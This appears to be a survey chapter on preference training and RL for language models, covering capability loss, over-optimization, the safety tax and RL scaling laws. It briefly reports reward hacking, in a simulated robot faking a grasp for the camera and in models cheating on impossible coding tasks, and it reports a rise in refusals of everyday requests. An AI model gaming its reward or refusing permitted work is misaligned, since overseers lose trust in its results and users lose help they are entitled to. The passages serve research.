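OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the example answers, then training it using PPO with a KL penalty to raise the learned score. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

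### What InstructGPT lost

The training made GPT-3 worse at several standard language tasks. The scores below are out of 100 and are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RL | RL with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Counting and comparing facts in a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
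| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translating French into English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The reward covered only the kinds of requests that OpenAI's customers made. More than half were for new text or ideas, about 18% were for classification or answers to questions, and nearly all were in English. Training on these requests could therefore damage the model's French without lowering the reward.

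The last column shows OpenAI's remedy, which was to keep some pretraining going during RL. The full objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(x′)]

where x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's answer, π_SFT is the model before RL, x′ is text from the pretraining data and γ sets the weight of the pretraining term. This recovered most of the losses and hardly changed how people rated the answers. In tests on the smallest model, raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength did not restore the lost scores, and it reduced the reward. The likely reason is that the penalty measures change only on customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining term covers many other kinds of text.

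The remedy worked less well without solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, while the model trained with the remedy scored 15.2. SFT alone had already lowered the score to 15.8, so the demonstrations probably lowered it more than the reward did.

Some of the loss may also come from style. DROP scores an answer by comparing its words with a short target. If the target is "25 to 44", a model that replies "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44" gets about half marks.

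According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found similar losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines a model's weights from before and after preference training, but some loss remained.

### GPT-4's exam scores and confidence

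The capability loss seen in InstructGPT was almost absent from GPT-4's exam results a year later. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions and the preference-trained model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. Style has little effect on multiple-choice scores, so these questions test knowledge more fairly than DROP does, although an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

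Preference training damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, 70% of them are right. On a sample of general-knowledge questions, the base model came close to this, and the preference-trained model was much further off.

The reweighting formula for RL with a KL penalty suggests how exam scores can stay the same while calibration gets worse. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and its preferred answer to such questions is right 70% of the time. The reward model scores the first answer 0.4 higher, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds by exp(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4, which raises the first answer's probability to about 0.95. The model still prefers the same answer, so it is still right 70% of the time, but it is now far too confident.

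Preference training doesn't always worsen calibration. *SuperHF* (2023) reports that preference training slightly improved the calibration of the base model LLaMA, cutting the squared error from 0.021 to 0.016, but worsened calibration when training started from a model that already followed instructions.

### Less varied writing

The same calculation applies to writing, where there may be no wrong answer. A right-or-wrong reward keeps correct answers in their original proportions, but a preference reward gives them different scores and shifts the model toward the higher-scoring ones. If a model writes rhyming poems 60% of the time and free verse 40%, and the reward model scores rhyme 0.4 higher, the ideal policy writes rhyming poems 92% of the time, even if readers like free verse nearly as much.

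A model can learn habits from the preferences of the people who rate its answers. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts.

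### When a higher score means a worse answer

Preference training can also worsen the answers it is meant to improve. If training optimizes the learned score too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimization.

Measuring reward model overoptimisation with human raters would require a huge number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of the raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the gold model. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model.

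Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The gold score followed

RL: d(α − β log d)
best-of-n: d(α − βd)

where best-of-n means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest learned score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. Setting the derivative of the RL curve to zero puts the peak at

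d = exp(α/β − 1)

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and returns to zero when d is about 12.2. The ratio between these two distances is always e, so a run has lost everything it gained when its KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from the training because they started from a higher score, but they peaked at about the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

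Random errors in the reward model can't produce this curve by themselves. If the learned score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, then on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, so quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

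The gold model also leaves out mistakes by the human judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

Later work found that over-optimization does not require a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' RL curve also fits these algorithms. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

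Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data can take a model. In their theory, the greatest possible gain in true quality is roughly

σ √(2 min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons can at best identify the best of about pM relevant answers, and the best of n draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log n. If p is 0.01, increasing the data from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million raises the limit by about 25%. Allowing K to go much beyond log(pM) brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

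The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent, whereas a real reward model learns patterns that apply to answers outside its training data. Even so, the predicted form closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, with R² between 97% and 99%.

### Safety training and reasoning models

Alignment training can reduce capability much more in reasoning models than it did in GPT-4. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five passes through 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of thinking and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning about harmful questions.

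| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much more likely to answer harmful questions. Training on DirectRefusal then almost eliminated harmful answers but cut the average reasoning score from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the level before reasoning training. This training probably taught the model to think briefly about everything, since all 1,000 examples contained the same short reasoning and none included an ordinary question.

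Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but in their other results, larger losses in reasoning didn't bring larger gains in safety. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by eight points without making the model any safer. It lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only one point, while harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's reasoning came from the larger DeepSeek-R1, so it was probably closer to the distilled model's own reasoning than to LIMO-32B's.

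*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this explanation by rewriting safety examples in the target model's own style. Models trained on the rewritten examples stayed as safe, and their average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than with the original DirectRefusal examples and 21.2% higher than with examples from R1-ACT, another dataset. Reasoning also declined more when the examples differed more from the model's own style, which is consistent with the on-policy explanation of forgetting.

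All of this damage came from imitating examples, so it says little about safety rewards. *SAVeR²* (2026) does use rewards. It first fine-tunes a model to reason about safety, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty and applies GRPO with several rewards that a program can check. The paper defines the tax as

J(θ₀) − J(θ)

when this is positive, where J is reasoning performance, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model after it.

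### Rewarding good traits

The best evidence that rewarding good behaviour need not reduce capability comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with invented conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, and each came with criteria for scoring the response. A baseline model was trained with the same amount of RL, using only the usual data.

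The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety, honesty and usefulness in health, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly worse on three. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model also cheated less on impossible coding tasks, scoring 40.0% for avoiding cheating compared with 13.6% for the baseline.

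The multi-field model lost nothing on the four capability tests.

| Test | Baseline (%) | Trait-trained (%) | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 66.2 | 71.0 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

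The gains in science and software are statistically significant, but Jagadeesh and colleagues don't explain them. Some of the gain may come from direct practice, since the added conversations included scientific research, mathematics and technical work, and one rewarded trait was fitting practical value into a short answer. The paper reports no repeat runs, so how much two runs of the same training would differ is unknown.

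The improvement in behaviour came more from the reward than from the conversations. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten safety and health tests they checked improved significantly. The trait reward also made the model refuse more everyday requests (2.7%, compared with 1.5% for the baseline), which the capability tests don't measure.

This experiment doesn't measure the alignment tax as *SAVeR²* defines it, because it compares two models after RL instead of one model before and after. Its result is more practical: using that 5% for ordinary training would not have given a developer a more capable model, as measured by these tests.

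### When to expect a large tax

The evidence doesn't support the 2025 survey's definition of the safety tax as an inevitable loss. The tax is large when developers train a model only on safety examples that look nothing like its own writing. It is small when the examples resemble what the model would write, or when developers continue ordinary pretraining alongside the reward. It can be absent when rewards for good behaviour are a small part of a broad RL mixture.

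I think the other data in the training mixture probably affects capability more than whether safety behavior is taught through demonstrations or rewards. InstructGPT lost 18 points on SQuADv2 when trained with RL alone, but none when pretraining updates were added. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same safety behavior, one with demonstrations and one with rewards, and keep the share of other data the same.

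## How skills grow with pretraining and reward compute

Most experiments on rewards start from one or two released models and run for a fixed time. They can't show what a larger model, more pretraining or ten times as much RL would achieve, or how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL. Scaling studies instead train many models with different amounts of compute and fit a curve to the results. The curve can predict skills reliably only if they grow smoothly, and since 2022 researchers have disputed whether they do.

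### Abilities that appear only in large models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOPs), at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

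In one experiment, fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only much larger models. Another team soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different design, so the model size at which instruction tuning starts to help is not fixed.

A large model's failure at a task is also weak evidence of a permanent limit. GPT-3 could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance on the same test without a major change to the architecture or objective.

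### How the scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model must write a 20-token answer exactly, and gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per token | Average loss per token | Exact match, 20 tokens | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
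|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.08% | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% | 87% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% | about 100% |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from about 1% to 36%. On a graph, the exact-match score would stay near zero and then climb steeply, while the loss would improve steadily. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that this argument is about predictability and does not rule out using exact-match scores.

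Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models that still scored close to chance. But many of the jumps in score they reported were on classification tasks, which have no long answer to match, and the loss did not show at what scale the score would rise sharply.

The reply also has weaknesses. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* criticises the numerical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across a large collection of benchmarks. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would give an emergence score of 8.5, below the threshold, although the last step is plainly a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. Results for models trained to add numbers still fell into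 two separate clusters, so the scoring can't be the only cause. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be real.

All-or-nothing scoring affects reward training as well as how progress looks on a graph, because an outcome reward is itself an all-or-nothing score. The last column of the table shows how often a GRPO group of 16 rollouts would contain at least one correct answer. At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, about one group in 80 would contain one, and at 0.90, nearly nine groups out of ten would. Smooth progress during pretraining can therefore cause a fairly sudden change in whether RL works at all.

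### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Model size is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, since a small model trained on more text can beat a larger one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used the pretraining loss instead. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

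On eight tasks, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two versions of the GSM8K word problems), models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.11 for the correct next token. Scores on these four then rose gradually. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this text and tokenizer.

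The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct choice instead of counting right answers. The Brier score, on which lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its score without any knowledge of the subject by spreading its probabilities more evenly. With four options, a model that puts 70% on a random choice and 10% on each of the others gets an average of 1.02, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75.

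An unfamiliar question format doesn't explain the late start either, because one of the tasks that improved early used a similar multiple-choice format. Du and colleagues suspect that the four late tasks are harder. In a much smaller experiment, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models of different sizes began to recall earlier parts of a sequence at nearly the same loss, although larger models needed fewer training examples to reach that loss.

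Most of the evidence suggests that exact-match scoring makes many skills seem to emerge more suddenly than they do, but that some skills stay at chance until pretraining loss falls low enough. None of these experiments used rewards, so they can't show whether this loss also predicts what RL will achieve.

### Chess as a test case

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. A chess model can be small enough to train many times, researchers can know exactly what is in its pretraining data, and a program can check every move.

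The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in human chess games from Lichess. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for special cases such as check. The vocabulary has only 81 tokens. The researchers removed every game containing a position from the puzzles they planned to use later.

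The researchers then fine-tuned the models to reason in chess moves rather than words, using 33,000 puzzles with machine-generated reasoning. To generate this reasoning, they had a pretrained 200-million-parameter model sample several ways the game might continue from each position. They arranged these continuations as a tree, wrote out its branches one after another, and added the continuation that a chess engine judged best as the answer.

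Finally, the team trained the models with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, using eight rollouts per puzzle. A rollout's reward was 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. Because RL takes a lot of compute, they ran this stage on only four model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), with 8 to 11 amounts of pretraining for each, for a total of 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

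RL raised pass@1 in every run. Pass@16 rose early in training for the smallest model. For the larger models, it stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and more pretraining often raised it more than RL did. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, but here the pretraining set is known.

### One formula for both stages

Shen and colleagues summarise the 36 runs with the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log10(C / C_ref)

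where the symbols mean:

- R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves on its first attempt.
- N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens.
- L is the pretraining loss, measured on human games left out of training.
- C is the compute spent on RL, in FLOPs.
- C_ref is a fixed reference amount, set to 10^20 FLOPs.
- f is the predicted score at that reference amount.
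- g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

The fitted level is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 exp(−12.85 L)

so a model with a loss of 0.50 should reach about 24% after 10^20 FLOPs of RL, and one with a loss of 0.48 about 30%. A small improvement in predicting human moves makes a large difference after RL.

The gain per tenfold increase is

g(N, T) = a + b log10 T + c log10 N

with fitted constants a, b and c. When the team left out each model size in turn and fitted the formula again, b stayed between 0.016 and 0.019 and c between 0.004 and 0.014. Ten times as much pretraining data therefore adds almost two points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times as many parameters adds about one point or less. Pretraining helps twice, by raising the score at a given amount of RL and by making further RL more productive.

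The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score rose from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOPs of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. Weakly pretrained models did not catch up through RL.

To test the formula, the researchers predicted each run from the other 35. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they used only the model's size and amount of data, and 1.0 when they also used its measured loss. When they left out every run of the largest model and predicted those runs from the rest, the error was 4.8 points, which is a fairer guide to the error to expect for bigger models.

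The formula predicts the level of a run's scores better than the shape of its curve. Using only model size and data, it fit the typical held-out run worse than a flat line at that run's own average. Some runs hardly improved, and for those even a small error makes the formula fit worse than a flat line.

### How to divide the compute

Under this formula, the return on RL falls as more compute goes into it. One extra unit adds

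g / (C × ln 10)

to the score, so doubling the RL compute halves the return on the next unit. At the best split, a unit of pretraining and a unit of RL add the same amount. Further pretraining gradually lowers the loss by less and less and also raises g, so both changes favour more RL as the budget grows.

For each budget, the researchers used the formula to compare hundreds of possible splits and 13 model sizes. The best share for RL rose from about 20% of total compute, at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, to about 28%, where the 680-million-parameter model does. The actual runs show the same trend, with RL's share rising from 5% to 32% along the best results for the 20-million-parameter model. A somewhat different split performs almost as well, but the whole range of near-best splits shifts towards RL as the budget grows.

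DeepSeek-R1 used a far smaller share of its compute for RL, but the chess result doesn't show that a larger share would have been better. Pretraining also has to teach a language model facts, languages and writing skill, which chess puzzles don't test. The best split depends on the goal, and a developer who can sample many answers and check them would do better with a larger share for pretraining.

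### Good moves and bad moves

Chess also let Shen and colleagues see how RL changed the probability of each legal move. They studied a 50-million-parameter model and sampled 128 chains of reasoning per puzzle to estimate its move probabilities before and after RL. They then sorted the positions by what happened to the correct move:

- It was already among the model's three most likely moves and became more likely.
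- It had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three.
- It stayed outside the top three, while the model's favourite wrong move became more likely.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, the other two changes became more common. On one of the hardest, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the correct move the most likely, although a different wrong move also kept a large share.

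Shen and colleagues call the rise of an unlikely correct move "tail discovery" and say that RL does more than sharpen. They have good evidence that RL does not sharpen evenly. If it did, raising all of the earlier model's move probabilities to the same power, as in power sampling, would produce the RL model. After 750 steps, the best single power, 1.35, accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models. A separate power for each position accounted for a median of 49%.

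But a move with a probability just under 5% is one the model already plays occasionally. In 16 attempts, the model would play it at least once 56% of the time, and even a move with a probability of 1% would appear at least once in 128 attempts 72% of the time. Many of these discoveries would therefore count as sharpening under the usual pass@k test. The experiment is better evidence that RL can make a rare correct move common than that it can find a move the model would never have played.

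Training strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly rises. About 70% of the RL puzzles came from the two easiest levels, so training may have reinforced habits that work on easy puzzles but mislead the model on harder ones, as we would expect from Fan's account of lost coverage.

RL also changed how the models reasoned. In the two runs the team examined closely, the models considered more alternatives and better moves, but did not look further ahead. Even late in training, few of the 50-million-parameter model's chains of thought contained the first four moves of the correct line, counting both sides.

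### The same pattern in mathematics

To see whether the pattern held outside chess, the team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They saved 14 checkpoints, starting at 10 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO on about 25,000 problems. Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster as RL compute grew.

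This supports the general finding but not the exact formula. The experiment used only one model size, so loss fell as training data grew, and the effect of lower loss can't be separated from the effect of more data. In Ring-Zero's comparison of two model sizes after zero RL, the better-pretrained model also performs better, but two points are too few to fit a curve.

### An S-shaped law for reward compute

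The straight line in the chess formula can't continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted a curve that levels off:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the score before RL, A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute, and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

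The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The team first compared options for training an 8-billion-parameter model in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested its parts in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They measured the average pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training collection.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data.

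The table gives the fitted values for several versions of ScaleRL. The team estimates the error in A at about 0.02.

| Version | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
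| Mathematics and code together, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |

A developer who stops training early could easily choose the version with the lower performance ceiling. After 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard version has made 93% of its eventual gain, while the version with longer answers, which has the higher ceiling, has made only 44%.

### What moves the ceiling and what changes the speed

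Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model all raised the ceiling. Two changes to the original recipe also raised it. Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the programs that generate and train on rollouts otherwise compute slightly different token probabilities. The other change replaced DAPO's loss with one called CISPO, which includes tokens that DAPO's limit would exclude but caps their weight.

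Other choices, including how to average the loss over tokens and how to normalise advantages, mainly affected speed. Continuously sending updated parameters to the machines that generate rollouts made training much faster because those machines spent less time idle. It had at most a small effect on the ceiling.

The distinction is not clear-cut. When Khatri and colleagues reversed the finished recipe's choices one at a time, most ceilings stayed within 0.02 of each other. Even returning to DAPO's loss or to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The precision fix still helped the larger Scout model, so these choices may protect against problems that appear only in some runs.

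When reward training levels off, the plateau may reflect the training recipe rather than the limit of what the model learned in pretraining. The same 8-billion-parameter model had ceilings from 0.52 to 0.645 depending on how the team trained it. Pretraining matters too. In the chess study, S-curves fitted to the ten runs of the 20-million-parameter model had ceilings from 0.12 to 0.47, and better-pretrained versions had higher ones. All of these ceilings are for average single-attempt accuracy, which can level off while coverage rises or falls.

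Batch size also affected general skill. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving even as the score on problems like those in training kept rising. Entropy fell at nearly the same rate per step with large and small batches, so it did not explain the difference.

### How far the curves extend

The chess formula's straight line approximates a short piece of the S-curve and quickly becomes inaccurate outside it. With ScaleRL's value of B, a line tangent to the curve at its midpoint predicts 83% of the total gain at twice the midpoint compute, compared with 79% for the curve. At ten times the midpoint compute, the line predicts 161% and the curve 99%.

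Cheng and colleagues tested both the straight line and the S-curve on the Qwen model they had trained on mathematics. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so they could not tell from the fit which would better predict the later steps. The run with mathematics alone then stayed closer to the straight line, while a run with added coding problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

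Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less so for coding and planning, which neither run improved steadily. This was a harder test of prediction than that of Khatri and colleagues, who mostly predicted scores on problems like those used in training. Developers who want to know how general skills will grow need predictions for subjects other than mathematics, and these are the least reliable.

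Cheng and colleagues also derived both curves from their theory of strategy selection. In a simplified case with one training problem, they calculate that the error stays below 1% if the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes by no more than 30 percentage points. The theory therefore explains why simple curves fit part of a run, but it gives no reason to trust them over a whole run.

The S-curve also never turns down, so it can't predict a collapse. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when more of its answers ran past the length limit. They found that training usually broke down once 10–15% of answers exceeded it, so this share is a useful warning sign.

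Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that there are no scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. They trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Their scaling laws worked well as long as they measured skill with Elo ratings instead of average game scores. Elo ratings depend on how often one player outscores another on the same level. In both games, the laws predicted ratings at ten times the compute with an error of about six percentage points in the win rate, and at a hundred times the compute with an error of about 11 points.

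The exception was in Craftax, where the larger of two networks did better at 10^14 FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. The researchers think this happened because the networks changed what they were learning. At first, the networks earned rewards by fighting enemies. Then they discovered an underground level that gave larger rewards and could be entered without fighting, and they stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from getting more experience with the same compute.

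These networks are far simpler than language models and had no pretraining, so the reversal may not carry over. But language models also train on mixtures of rewards, and one reward can displace the behaviour another was meant to teach, even while the average score follows a smooth curve.

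## Using rewards during pretraining

Developers normally start RL only after pretraining. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that models should instead learn to reason from rewards at the start. They later retitled the paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*.

### The case for rewards from the start

A model can get better at predicting text by learning which tokens often appear together, without learning the process that produced the text. From lines such as "5 + 3 = 8", it can learn where the equals sign goes without learning to add. Most text also gives results without the reasoning that led to them. Han and colleagues suspect that pretraining on such text leaves a model with habits that later RL can't undo, because during RL the model mainly tries what it already tends to do.

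They first tested whether models could apply familiar algorithms in two obscure programming languages. The prompts contained the full rules and worked examples. In one language, with a single example, five models printed two-letter words correctly at most 3% of the time. OpenAI's o1, which had received extensive RL, succeeded 71% of the time, but it almost never sorted five items correctly. This shows that reasoning transfers poorly. However, o1 had also gone through ordinary pretraining before RL, so its lead is not evidence against training in that order.

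Their second experiment used the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before RL, and its successor AlphaZero surpassed it using RL alone. The two systems differed in other ways, so Han and colleagues trained their own players on a small 9×9 board. The player trained only by RL won every game against one that imitated experts. Against players trained by imitation and then RL, it won 66% of games when their KL penalty was 0.1 and 92% when the penalty was 0.5. The team accepts that both methods could reach the same level of play without the penalty and with unlimited training. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a strong KL penalty than against imitation.

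In the third experiment, Qwen 1.5B had to identify perpendicular vectors in multiple-choice questions. The model scored 89% on test questions before further training, 93% after RL and 80% after SFT followed by RL. The SFT examples gave only the answer, so the model stopped reasoning, and RL did not restore it. Every version had already been pretrained normally, because training a language model from scratch with rewards is still very difficult.

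### Why random text earns nothing

An untrained language model picks tokens almost at random. With a vocabulary of 40,000, it would write a particular five-token answer about once in 10^23 attempts, so GRPO would have no successes to learn from. Go doesn't have this problem because one player wins even when both move at random.

Han and colleagues propose starting with artificial tasks that have a very small vocabulary. With ten tokens to choose from, a random model finds a five-token answer once in 100,000 attempts. They would then enlarge the vocabulary in stages and move to ordinary language by keeping the network's middle layers and replacing those that handle input and output. They would also store facts in a separate memory and give the reasoning network only a short stretch of text at a time, so it has fewer accidental patterns to learn. They acknowledge that artificial tasks may not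 teach the reasoning that language requires, and that knowledge and reasoning may be hard to separate.

Next-token prediction avoids the search problem because the text supplies the right token. Its gradient can be written as a policy gradient,

∇log π(x) = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

where x is the actual next token, the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, and the reward R(a) is 1/π(x) if a is x and 0 otherwise. A correct token with a probability of 1 in 40,000 therefore has a reward of 40,000, which exactly makes up for its rarity. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) starts from this equivalence and changes the reward during pretraining, by rescaling it for the correct token and suppressing wrong tokens according to their rank. The aim is to leave later RL with a better range of answers to explore.

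### How early RL starts to work

A less radical option is to begin with text prediction and add rewards earlier than usual. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) measured how early this works. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints throughout. They then trained copies of each checkpoint with GRPO, with SFT, or with SFT followed by GRPO, until the scores stopped improving. The problems came from OpenMathInstruct, which has about 23 solutions per problem. Ordinary SFT used one solution per problem, while GRPO used only the final answer.

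RL worked on grade-school problems very early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, direct RL beat SFT on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL. This may be partly because the pretraining text was 20% mathematics and included instruction data. The early model also had some correct answers to learn from. If it solved each problem 2% of the time, about 48% of groups of 32 rollouts would contain at least one correct answer.

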